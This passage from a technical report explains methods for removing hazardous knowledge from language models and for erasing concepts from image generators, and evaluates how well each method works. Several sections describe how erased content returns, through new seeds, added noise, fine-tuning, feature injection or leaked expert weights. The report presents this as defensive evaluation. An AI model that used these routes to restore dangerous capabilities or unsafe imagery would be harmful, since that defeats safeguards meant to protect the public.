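In their more realistic experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The capability to be removed was knowledge of biology, which Wikipedia's topic classifier identified as the subject of about 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table expresses each model's error as lost training compute. A loss of 38%, for example, means that an ordinary model would have reached the same error with 38% less compute.

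| Method | Loss on biology | Loss on medicine, chemistry and environment | Loss on other subjects | Fine-tuning steps to restore biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |

The negative numbers are gains. The filtered models used the same amount of computing on fewer subjects, so they trained more on the rest. Shilov and colleagues give the general compute penalty of masking as 5% in one place and 6% in another. Either is modest for a model of this size, but 5% of a leading company's training budget is a lot of money.

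The last column comes from a relearning test, in which they fine-tuned each model on equal parts biology and other text until its error on biology matched that of the unfiltered model. A model treated with RMU, a common unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal processing of unwanted text, reached that point after only 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The masked model took seven times as long. It needed 92 million tokens, about two-thirds of all the biology in the original training data, which suggests that it was learning much of the subject again rather than recovering knowledge it still had.

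However, masking did not clearly beat filtering on this test. The masked model was slightly worse at general subjects than either filtered model, which might by itself slow relearning. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with partly trained filtered models that were equally good at general subjects, it took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one. It also recovered faster at the start, which they interpret as a sign that some of the biology had been removed only superficially. The case for masking is therefore that it is as durable as filtering and preserves more of the neighbouring sciences than a strict filter does. The experiment used encyclopedia articles on biology, not weapons research, and models too small to score meaningfully on a test such as WMDP.

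### Larger models and separate modules

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once and to models with up to 5 billion weights. Its method, GRAM, gives every layer a large core and one small module for each sensitive subject. A virology paper runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Ordinary text always updates the core, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the core works with or without a module.

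For that experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject made up about 0.25% of the data, much less than biology's share in the Wikipedia experiment. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering did. When only half of the data was labelled, GRAM removed considerably more than filtering did.

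In the runs from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the larger models lost more of their ability in the removed subject relative to an unfiltered model of the same size, but they were still better at it than the smaller models. GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, but the test was easy because Roland and colleagues used only about half a million tokens for each subject, little more than 1% of the amount in the training data. They expect that fine-tuning on more data would partly restore the ability even in filtered models.

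A simpler method, training one model on filtered data and then teaching it each sensitive subject in a separate LoRA add-on, did almost as well as GRAM. GRAM did better when Roland and colleagues switched on several subjects together and when labels were missing. A developer who has reliable labels and needs one subject at a time may gain little from GRAM's more complicated training.

In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) divided the training data by source instead of by subject. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others, from which each article activated its own random set of 100. Switching off an article's set removed facts found only in that article and preserved facts that also appeared elsewhere,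 much as retraining without the article did. The method is better suited to removing a single work for a publisher than to removing weapons knowledge, because a dangerous fact that appears in twenty papers would be stored in the shared units. The developer would have to group all twenty papers as one source, which brings back the labelling problem.

All of these methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from mixture-of-experts models that are already trained. Each layer of such a model has many alternative blocks (experts), and a router picks a few of them for each token. The paper's method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer. During further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts, general text updates only the old ones, and the router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts.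 The developer then deletes the new experts.

One of the models Jin and colleagues treated, Qwen3.5, has 35 billion weights and originally answered 83.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Deleting the new experts lowered this score only to 62.9%, so much of the knowledge had stayed in the old weights. Applying RMU to the remaining weights lowered it further, to 32.4%. After both steps, the model's score on MMLU, the general test, had fallen from 82.4% to 77.2%.

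They report that the biology score rose only to 42.8% after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions. But they kept the new experts in place during this fine-tuning and deleted them afterwards. Only the developer can do that, because the released model doesn't include those experts. When Jin and colleagues deleted the experts before fine-tuning, the score rose to 63.0%, almost exactly what it was before RMU, even though they had left life-science material out of the fine-tuning data. Intern-S2, another of their models, also returned to its earlier score, while Gemma 4 recovered only part of the way. In the first two models, fine-tuning therefore seems to have undone the suppression and left the deletion intact. An attacker would fine-tune on hazardous text and could expect to recover more.

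### One version for vetted users and another for release

With filtering, a company has to train a separate model for each combination of sensitive subjects it wants to offer. Roland and colleagues needed five filtered models to match five settings of one GRAM model, whose four modules allow sixteen settings. A provider could give only a vaccine laboratory access to the virology module, without running a second large model.

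The full version also has to be good at the sensitive subject, which conflicts with strict isolation. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the model was poor at biology even before deletion, with a loss of 85%, because all the labelled biology had to fit into the small reserved part. When they enlarged that part and let biology text update some of the shared weights, the loss before deletion fell to 30%, but the loss after deletion also fell, from 99% to 88%. REX, which starts from a model that already knows the subject, has less of this problem. After the same fine-tuning, Jin and colleagues' full version of Qwen3.5 scored 81.7% on hazardous biology, and the untreated model scored 84.0%.

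A developer who keeps both versions also has to protect the deleted experts from theft. Putting these experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8% with no further training. If the experts leaked, anyone with the public model could do the same, and the developer could not recall either file. A developer who filters the data and trains only one model has no such file to protect.

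The scheme is still a research proposal. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not tested it at the scale of its leading models or applied it to any version of Claude. The GRAM results measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help someone carry out a task. Roland and colleagues also have not yet worked out how to train a GRAM model to follow instructions, which almost every commercial model has to do. The REX results suggest that this stage matters a great deal, since the order of fine-tuning and deletion changed the final score by 20 points.

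Anthropic also warns that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. There are already signs of this. When Jin and colleagues removed hazardous biology, 57–75% of the points their models lost on MMLU were in biology and health, which make up only 15% of its questions. Vetted users would keep that knowledge, but the public version would be a worse tutor for a medical student.

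## How is a concept erased from a trained image generator?

Concept erasure edits a finished image generator, so it suits a developer who doesn't want to train another. The fastest methods take seconds, and many need only a word for the unwanted content, not pictures of it. Most of the research uses Stable Diffusion 1.4, which is old and small, but using the same model makes the methods easy to compare.

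### How a prompt steers the picture

Stable Diffusion has three parts, as Kim and Qi (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. A text encoder turns the prompt into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token. A network called a U-Net removes noise from a compressed version of the picture. A decoder then expands the result to full size.

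The text reaches the U-Net through cross-attention layers. In such a layer, each position in the unfinished picture produces a vector called a query, and each token of the prompt produces a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key and mixes the values accordingly:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the number of entries in each key. The softmax turns the match scores into shares that add up to 1. With the prompt "a church by a lake", positions near the top of the picture might take most of their information from "church" and positions near the bottom from "lake". Two grids of weights compute the keys and values from the text, so changing these grids changes what a word contributes to the picture.

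To make the picture follow the prompt more closely, the program runs the U-Net twice at each step, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(x_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(x_t, c) - \epsilon(x_t)]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy picture at step $t$, $c$ is the prompt, $\epsilon$ is the noise the network predicts, and $\alpha$ is a number above 1. Suppose the network predicts 0.2 at one point of the picture with the empty prompt and 0.3 with $c$. With $\alpha$ = 7.5, the program uses 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 0.95.

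A developer can edit the text encoder, the cross-attention layers or the other layers of the U-Net. An edited text encoder also works in other generators that use the same encoder. An edit to cross-attention changes how a word affects the picture. The other U-Net layers form the picture itself, so an edit there can affect a subject even when the prompt doesn't name it. All three kinds of edit rely on an assumption described in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), that the model represents different concepts at least partly separately. If it doesn't, erasing one concept will damage others.

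Some methods instead change the guidance formula during image generation, leaving the weights unchanged. Like an external filter, this is gating, and anyone who has the model can remove it.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota and colleagues published Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) in 2023, and many later methods build on its training target. The aim is to make a picture less probable the more clearly it shows the concept $c$:

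$$p_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \frac{p(x)}{p(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

The original model generates picture $x$ with probability $p(x)$, $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability that $x$ shows the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. Taking logarithms and then gradients gives

$$\nabla \log p_{\text{new}}(x) = \nabla \log p(x) - \eta\, \nabla \log p(c \mid x)$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(c \mid x) = p(x \mid c)\,p(c)/p(x)$. Since $p(c)$ is the same for every picture, its gradient is zero, and

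$$\nabla \log p(c \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c) - \nabla \log p(x)$$

The gradients on the right are score functions, and a diffusion model's noise predictions estimate them up to a common factor. Substituting the predictions gives the target for the edited model, and the training loss is the squared distance from it. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}} = \mathbb{E}\left\| \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)]\Big)\right\|_2^2$$

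The weights $\theta^*$ belong to a frozen copy of the original model, and the weights $\theta$ belong to the copy being trained. The term $\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)$ is the frozen copy's prediction for an empty prompt. The term in square brackets is the change in that prediction when the prompt names the concept, and the minus sign in front of $\eta$ reverses this change. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over noisy images and steps. Training needs no collected images because the frozen model supplies all the targets. *CRCE* (2025) calls this self-distillation.

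In the example above, the predictions were 0.2 without the concept and 0.3 with it, so with $\eta$ = 1 the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Guidance then pushes the picture away from the concept instead of strengthening it. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays at 0.2, the program computes 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.55, compared with 0.95 for the original model.

ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers and is meant for concepts that depend on particular words, such as an artist's name. ESD-u changes only the other layers and is meant for content such as nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

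The loss includes only one concept, so it neither protects other subjects nor covers synonyms. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how much the model's noise predictions changed for related words. They changed a lot for "naked" but little for "sexual" and "erotic". The edited model still produced nudity for 20% of a set of ordinary prompts that always produced it in the original model.

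### Unified Concept Editing

Keys and values are linear functions of the text vectors. A developer can therefore calculate new weights for them directly, without any training. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2024, does this. Let $W_0$ be the original grid that computes the keys or the values. UCE looks for a new grid $W$ that treats each unwanted concept $c_i$ as the old grid treated a harmless substitute $c_i^*$, and leaves a list of other concepts $c_j$ as they were:

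$$\min_W \sum_i \|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|^2 + \sum_j \|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_i W_0c_i^*c_i^\top + \sum_j W_0c_jc_j^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_i c_ic_i^\top + \sum_j c_jc_j^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

Suppose that each text vector has only two numbers and that $W_0$ leaves vectors unchanged. The developer wants "church", (1, 0), to behave like the neutral word "photo", (0, 1). The list of concepts to preserve contains "photo" itself and "cathedral", (0.8, 0.6), which points in nearly the same direction as "church". The formula gives

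$$W = \begin{pmatrix}0.64 & 0.48\\ 1.48 & 1.36\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1.64 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 1.36\end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0.32 & 0.24\\ 0.68 & 0.76\end{pmatrix}$$

| Word | Wanted output | Output before the edit | Output after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| church | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.32, 0.68) |
| cathedral | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.40, 1.00) |
| photo | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.24, 0.76) |

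"Church" has moved about two-thirds of the way to "photo". "Cathedral" has moved 59% as far as "church", although the developer wanted it to stay where it was. Least squares minimises the total error, so it may not put any single concept exactly where the developer wanted it, just as a fitted line can miss every point. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues prove in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* that the more a preserved concept overlaps with the erased one, the further the edit must move it.

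Real text vectors have hundreds of numbers, which leaves more room, but a real model also has many more concepts to preserve. When Zhang and colleagues erased churches from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with UCE, an image classifier's accuracy on pictures of churches fell from 84% to 4%, and its accuracy on nine other objects fell by an average of 15 percentage points.

### Preserving the neighbours

One way to limit this damage is to choose a better substitute. Most early methods redirect every unwanted concept to the same neutral phrase or to an empty prompt. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single substitute is not the best choice, because erasing a concept affects some of the remaining concepts more than others. The paper's method, AGE, picks a different substitute for each concept.

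Zhang and colleagues' double-projection method, presented at the CVPR conference in 2026, instead makes preservation a strict condition. The first projection builds the substitute from the part of the unwanted concept that lies in the space spanned by concepts the developer considers safe. The second restricts the change in weights, $\Delta W$, to directions orthogonal to every preserved concept. If $C$ holds the preserved concepts, then $\Delta W C = 0$, so their keys and values cannot change.

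In the two-dimensional example, preserving both "cathedral" and "photo" would leave no direction free, so "church" could not move. If the developer preserves only "cathedral", it stays at (0.8, 0.6) and "church" moves exactly to (0, 1), but "photo" also moves, from (0, 1) to (1.33, −0.33). With longer vectors the side effects should be much smaller, particularly because the method picks the smallest change that satisfies the condition. It still guarantees preservation only for the concepts on the list and their combinations.

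Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten objects, erasing one at a time from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Before any edit, the classifier recognised 85.9% of the pictures.

| Method | Accuracy on the erased object | Average loss on the other nine | Time for the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7.2% | 19.5 points | 11 minutes |
| AGE | 9.6% | 5.6 points | 91 minutes |
| UCE | 7.8% | 6.7 points | 7 seconds |
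| Double projection | 0.8% | 2.4 points | 7 seconds |

In theory, the last method should lose nothing on the preserved objects, but its condition does not cover the signal that the model adds to each word's vector to mark the word's position in the prompt. The tests also used only objects and artists' styles. A church is an easy target because it has a name and a shape, whereas sexual content can appear under many descriptions.

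### Erasure that depends less on the wording

SafeGen, a 2024 method for removing sexually explicit content, avoids the problem of wording by editing the U-Net's self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other and receive no information from the prompt. The training data pair explicit pictures with versions in which a mosaic hides the nudity, and harmless pictures with themselves. The layers learn to turn explicit shapes into a mosaic regardless of the prompt. But the developer has to collect explicit images, which ESD and UCE do not need. Collecting sexual images of children for this purpose would be illegal in most places.

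Adversarial training keeps the text-based approach but erases more than one phrase. AdvUnlearn uses ESD's loss. During training, it repeatedly searches for a prompt that makes the edited model respond as the original did to the concept, then erases that prompt too. A second term in the loss penalises changes to the model's predictions for harmless prompts. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn resisted attacks best when it changed the text encoder rather than the U-Net.

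Automated searches for unusual prompts still recover erased concepts from most edited models, and the edits that resist them best tend to do the most damage to unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues designed AEGIS to improve resistance while reducing this damage. It looks for a text vector near the centre of a group of related words and trains the model to move away from that target instead of from "nudity" alone. On the ordinary prompts mentioned above, AdvUnlearn's model produced nudity 15% of the time, and adding this target reduced the rate to 1.4%.

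### Newer generators

Newer generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX replace the U-Net with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. They are also trained by flow matching, in which the network predicts a velocity, the direction and speed at which a noisy picture should change to become a finished one. ESD's loss instead compares noise predictions. For this reason, *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls the original ESD method fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3, and Zhang and colleagues left it out of their tests on FLUX.

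The principle still applies, but the formula has to change. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes an adaptation that applies the same subtraction to velocities and penalizes attention from the image to the concept's tokens. The paper also describes DVE, which needs no training and treats a concept as a direction within the velocity.

Closed-form edits transfer more easily because they only need a weight matrix that processes the text. On FLUX, Zhang and colleagues applied UCE and double projection to the layers that produce the text vectors. Accuracy on the erased objects fell from 90.6% to 23.9% with UCE and to 1.0% with double projection, while accuracy on the other objects fell by 2.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. UCE barely worked for some objects, leaving accuracy at 63% for churches and 76% for golf balls. A method's success on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is therefore a poor guide to how well it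 will work on a current model.

### How well do the methods erase sexual content?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 13 methods and settings on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They collected 5,637 prompts and had three people label the pictures the original model made from them. Nudity appeared in 16% of the pictures, and 42% contained nudity, violence or horror.

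Offensive wording in a prompt was a poor guide to whether the model would draw an unsafe picture. A text classifier rated every prompt in a set from the message board 4chan as highly toxic, but only 23% of the resulting pictures were unsafe. Prompts from the image site Lexica had much milder wording, yet 54% of their pictures were unsafe. A list of banned words would therefore block many harmless requests and miss many that produce unsafe pictures.

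The main measure is the erasure proportion, $(N_0 - N)/N_0$, where $N_0$ is the number of unsafe pictures from the original model and $N$ the number from the edited one. Chen and colleagues also measured image quality with FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. A lower FID is better. They tested each method on erasing nudity, violence and horror together, and the table gives the pooled results.

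| Method | Changes the weights? | Erasure proportion | FID on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | No | 91.8% | 33.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium setting | No | 58.4% | 24.0 |
| SalUn | Yes | 64.0% | 24.7 |
| MACE | Yes | 33.5% | 51.2 |
| Concept Ablation | Yes | 29.0% | 19.3 |
| ESD-x | Yes | 7.9% | 18.6 |
| ESD-u | Yes | 5.4% | 17.8 |

AdvUnlearn removed 70.6% of the unsafe pictures, the most of any method that changes weights, but it took the longest to train. UCE removed 26.1%. Safe Latent Diffusion removed the most overall, but it is gating because it only alters the guidance formula during generation.

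Chen and colleagues also checked whether nudity erasure removed the right body parts. For each method, they subtracted the erasure proportion for other exposed parts, such as feet and bellies, from the proportion for breasts, genitals and buttocks. A positive score means the method erased these at a higher rate than the other parts. ESD-x scored +10 points and SalUn scored −6. SalUn uses explicit pictures to choose which weights to change, and Chen and colleagues suspect it came to associate the whole human body with nudity.

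In *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, a later comparison that covers only nudity, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) generated 20 pictures from each of 200 prompts for nude pictures. They also used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to score how well the pictures matched harmless versions of the prompts ("a person" instead of "a nude person").

| Model | Pictures with nudity | Match with harmless prompts | FID |
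|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 0.247 | 17.8 |
| UCE | 33% | 0.241 | 18.1 |
| MACE | 31% | 0.244 | 18.8 |
| ESD | 13% | 0.221 | 18.5 |
| ACE | 12% | 0.236 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 2% | 0.200 | 23.0 |

ESD was close to useless in the first comparison but removed about 85% of the nude pictures in the second. MACE had the worst image quality in the first and nearly normal quality in the second. The prompts and classifiers differed, but the main reason is probably that the first study used the methods to erase 14 keywords at once, from "nudity" to "distorted face", with settings recommended for other tasks. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute ESD's poor result to its sensitivity to such settings. A developer can't rely on a published ranking without repeating the test on the exact edit planned for release.

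SalUn's results are more consistent. In both studies it erased a great deal, and there are signs that it made pictures of people worse in general. A model that draws people badly will also draw few nudes, so a low count of nudes doesn't show that SalUn removed only nudity unless the model is also tested on harmless pictures of people.

### Blocking the prompt or removing the picture

All these scores come from prompting the edited model for the concept and checking the images, so they cannot distinguish between the two kinds of change described in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025). In guidance-based avoidance, the concept's name no longer produces images of it, but the model can still generate them in other ways. In destruction-based removal, the model becomes less likely to generate such images at all.

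The first kind of edit lowers $p(x \mid c)$, the probability of picture $x$ given a prompt for the concept, but may leave $p(x)$ unchanged. The second kind lowers $p(x)$. ESD's derivation starts from the aim of lowering $p(x)$, but its loss trains the model only on prompts that name the concept, so the model can reach the training target by changing only its response to those prompts.

To find out which kind of change a method makes, Lu and colleagues erased ten objects and three styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried other ways of getting the edited models to produce the erased concepts. In one test, the original model carried out the first five of 50 denoising steps and the edited model finished the picture. In another, they added extra noise during generation so that the model could reach a wider range of images, and kept the picture that best matched the concept from several attempts.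 The table gives the share of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, and the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Original model starts the picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 32.5% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
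| Task vector | 2.2% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

Judging by the first column, all seven methods seem to have worked. In the next two columns, the first three methods clearly behave like a blocked route. RECE, which repeats a UCE-style edit for any text vectors that still produce the concept, does better with extra noise but not when the original model starts the picture.

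The last three methods come closer to removal. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at predicting the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy to get better at the concept, then changes the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO combines a search for prompts that still produce the concept with further fine-tuning. All three did much more damage to unrelated concepts, which suggests that reducing $p(x)$ for one subject without affecting others is harder than cutting the subject's link to a word.

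Even with STEREO, the concept appeared in 21% of the pictures when the original model did the first ten steps instead of the first five. This test may be too harsh, because the original model has already put some of the concept into the unfinished picture and the edited model only has to continue it. But UCE and gradient ascent received the same unfinished pictures, so the large gap between them must come from the edits.

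Inpainting, in which the model fills in a hidden part of a picture, was a less informative test. The classifier recognised the concept in 62–69% of the pictures for every method, compared with 78% for the original model. But it was applied to the whole picture, and the visible part alone may have been enough for recognition. A measure restricted to the filled-in area separated the methods better and again favoured STEREO. It also showed that after the task-vector method was used to erase Van Gogh's style, the model could still fill in a recognisable *Starry Night*.

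Lu and colleagues also looked at what the models drew in place of the erased concept. As the erasure grew stronger, gradient ascent and the task-vector method often led to one consistent replacement, while the two versions of ESD led to a variety of pictures. This fits the distinction, because if the word still guides the model towards a region it can no longer draw, the model should draw something nearby each time, whereas if the guidance itself is broken, it could draw anything. Lu and colleagues point out that avoidance can sometimes give consistent replacements too.

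### Different starting noise

A concept can also come back without any special technique, simply because the seed changes, which is the number that determines a picture's starting noise. Many evaluations use one fixed seed for each prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues took the prompts that gave a picture without nudity with the fixed seed and tried each with 20 other seeds. Nudity reappeared in 25% of the new pictures for UCE, 22% for MACE, 7% for ESD, 4% for ACE and 1% for SalUn. For Forget-Me-Not, an early method that weakens the concept's cross-attention, the figure was 55%.

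They call this probabilistic forgetting and argue that single-seed tests create an illusion of safety. That claim is too strong for the average failure rate, since ESD failed on 14% of the pictures with one seed and 12.75% with 20. If anything, the single-seed test slightly overstated the problem. But it can't show that a particular prompt is safe. If every prompt that passed had a 7% chance of failing on each new seed, someone who generated ten pictures from one of them would get at least one nude about half the time.

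Komaei Koma and colleagues argue that methods such as ESD train on randomly chosen noise, although only some of these starting points lead to the concept. Many updates therefore train on starting points that were already safe, and they say training longer would damage other pictures. They instead draw 20 starting points at a time, use a classifier to find the four most likely to produce the concept, and train only on those. This reduced ESD's failures from 510 to 201 in 4,000 pictures and ACE's from 491 to 60. Image quality changed slightly, in both directions. Failures also fell on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Rare starting points may still produce the concept, and the researchers do not claim to have ruled this out.

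ACE may perform well partly because, unlike ESD, it also changes the predictions for the empty prompt. This should make the concept less likely to appear even when the prompt does not mention it. The study did not test this explanation.

### Looking inside the edited model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, examined the network's internal values with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a long list of internal values as a combination of a few features, some of which correspond to recognisable things. They trained the autoencoders on the original model, then found which features responded to cats by giving that model pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog" in the same scene. They then picked features whose response had weakened after erasure and added the original model's average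 response back to the edited model's internal values during generation, without changing the weights or the prompt. As a control, they made equally strong changes to random features.

The study tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts. Of the 78 combinations, 67 had enough usable examples, and the concept came back in 40 of those 67 by the study's detector-based criterion. Objects and nudity returned in 26 of 28 combinations, compared with 14 of 39 for styles, characters and logos. Where nudity had been erased, the detector found it in 48–77% of the pictures, depending on the erasure method, and in at most 6% for the random control.

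These figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call the main experiment exploratory because they chose their procedure after seeing some of the test results, and the count of 40 uses the better of two settings for each combination. For cats erased with UCE, the main experiment gave a recovery rate of 76%. In a fresh test with the procedure fixed in advance, cats were recovered in 7 of 48 pictures (15%), compared with none for the control. That result fell short of their threshold for recovery. The detector also sometimes counted cat fur without a cat. In a small check, though, human raters accepted 10 of 20 treated pictures as showing the right animal in the right scene, and only 1 of 20 control pictures.

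It is also unclear how much of the recovered concept was still in the edited model. The added signal came from the original model and could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't ask for it. The edited model may have kept its knowledge of cats, or it may have drawn a cat from the information Shi and colleagues supplied. Five of the six methods changed only the cross-attention layers, so the layers that do most of the drawing kept their original weights and could probably still draw a cat.

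A stricter test would give the same signal to a model trained from scratch without cats. If that model could not use the signal to produce cats, the edited model must have relied on something it had kept. The audits instead compare edited models with the original. That comparison shows how incomplete the removal was only if the concept returns without outside help. The tests with new seeds meet this condition, since they need only an ordinary prompt. Fine-tuning, which requires access to the weights, can also bring erased concepts back.

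## How is knowledge removed from a trained language model?

It is harder to specify what a language model should forget than what an image generator should stop drawing. A developer can aim an image edit at the word "church", but no single word stands for knowledge of how to break into computers, which consists of thousands of facts about software, networks and passwords. The developer therefore defines the subject by example, with a forget set of documents about it and a retain set of ordinary text. Training then resumes from the finished model, with a loss that has two parts:

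$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first part falls as the model gets worse at the forget set or, in some methods, as its internal values on that text change. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, rises if the model gets worse at the retain set. Most unlearning methods differ mainly in the first part.

In Axios' *Machine forgetting* (2024), Peter Triantafillou of the University of Warwick, who helped to organise an unlearning competition, describes unlearning as a "tug of war" between forgetting some data and continuing to work on the rest. The goals conflict because the model uses the same weights for both sets of data.

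A forget set is also only a sample of what the developer wants to remove. The sensitive biology papers collected for WMDP can serve as one, but a model learns virology from many other documents. Unlearning has to generalize from those papers to other facts the developer wants to remove, without affecting the rest of the model's knowledge of biology.

### Gradient ascent

Pretraining shifts the weights to lower the error, −log *p*, on each token. Gradient ascent shifts them to raise the error on the forget set. Written as a quantity to minimise, its loss is

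$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $p_\theta(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the text $x$, found by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A developer can run this with ordinary training software and one changed sign.

The changed sign also removes what keeps ordinary training stable, which is that updates shrink as the model learns. Just before the model outputs its probabilities, it computes a score for every possible next token. If the correct token has probability *p*, ordinary training pushes its score up with a force proportional to 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.99 when *p* is 1% to 0.1 when *p* is 90%. Gradient ascent pushes the score down with the same force, so it starts gently on text that the model knows well and pushes harder as the model forgets. It also has no natural stopping point, because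 the error it maximizes has no upper limit. The error is 4.6 when *p* is 1%, 13.8 when it is one in a million and 27.6 when it is one in a trillion.

Most of the tokens in a hazardous document are harmless. A paper about a virus is full of words like "the", "of" and "was", and gradient ascent lowers the probability of all of them. The loss doesn't specify which tokens should become more likely instead, so the probability can shift to tokens that make no sense. The weights that produce "the" in a virology paper also produce it in a recipe, so the damage spreads to unrelated text. After too much gradient ascent, a model may repeat one token or write gibberish whatever the prompt.

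A retain set slows this down, but the combined loss may still have no minimum, because the forget term can keep falling forever while the retain term cannot fall below the lowest error the model can achieve on ordinary text. The developer has to stop the training by hand, before it ruins the model but not so early that much of the knowledge remains.

### Negative preference optimisation

Researchers introduced negative preference optimisation (NPO) in 2024 to give gradient ascent a brake. They adapted it from a common way of training chatbots, in which the training data consist of pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. NPO treats every text in the forget set as a rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. Its loss is

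$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta^*}(x)}$$

The weights $\theta^*$ belong to a frozen copy of the original model, so $r$, which starts at 1, measures how much less probable the text has become since unlearning began. The setting $\beta$ is often around 0.1. Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, this loss has a lower bound, because log(1 + $r^\beta$) cannot fall below zero.

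Differentiating the loss gives the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight for each text:

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\big[\,w\,\nabla \log p_\theta(x)\big], \qquad w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $w$ is 1 and the two methods do the same thing. As the text becomes less probable, $w$ shrinks towards zero. The table shows how quickly this happens for $\beta$ = 0.1, assuming for simplicity that each step of gradient ascent lowers the logarithm of the text's probability by 1 and each step of NPO lowers it by $w$.

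| Probability of the text compared with the original model | Weight $w$ | Steps with gradient ascent | Steps with NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.18 | 23 | about 57 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.02 | 46 | about 520 |
| $10^{-30}$ | 0.002 | 69 | about 5,000 |

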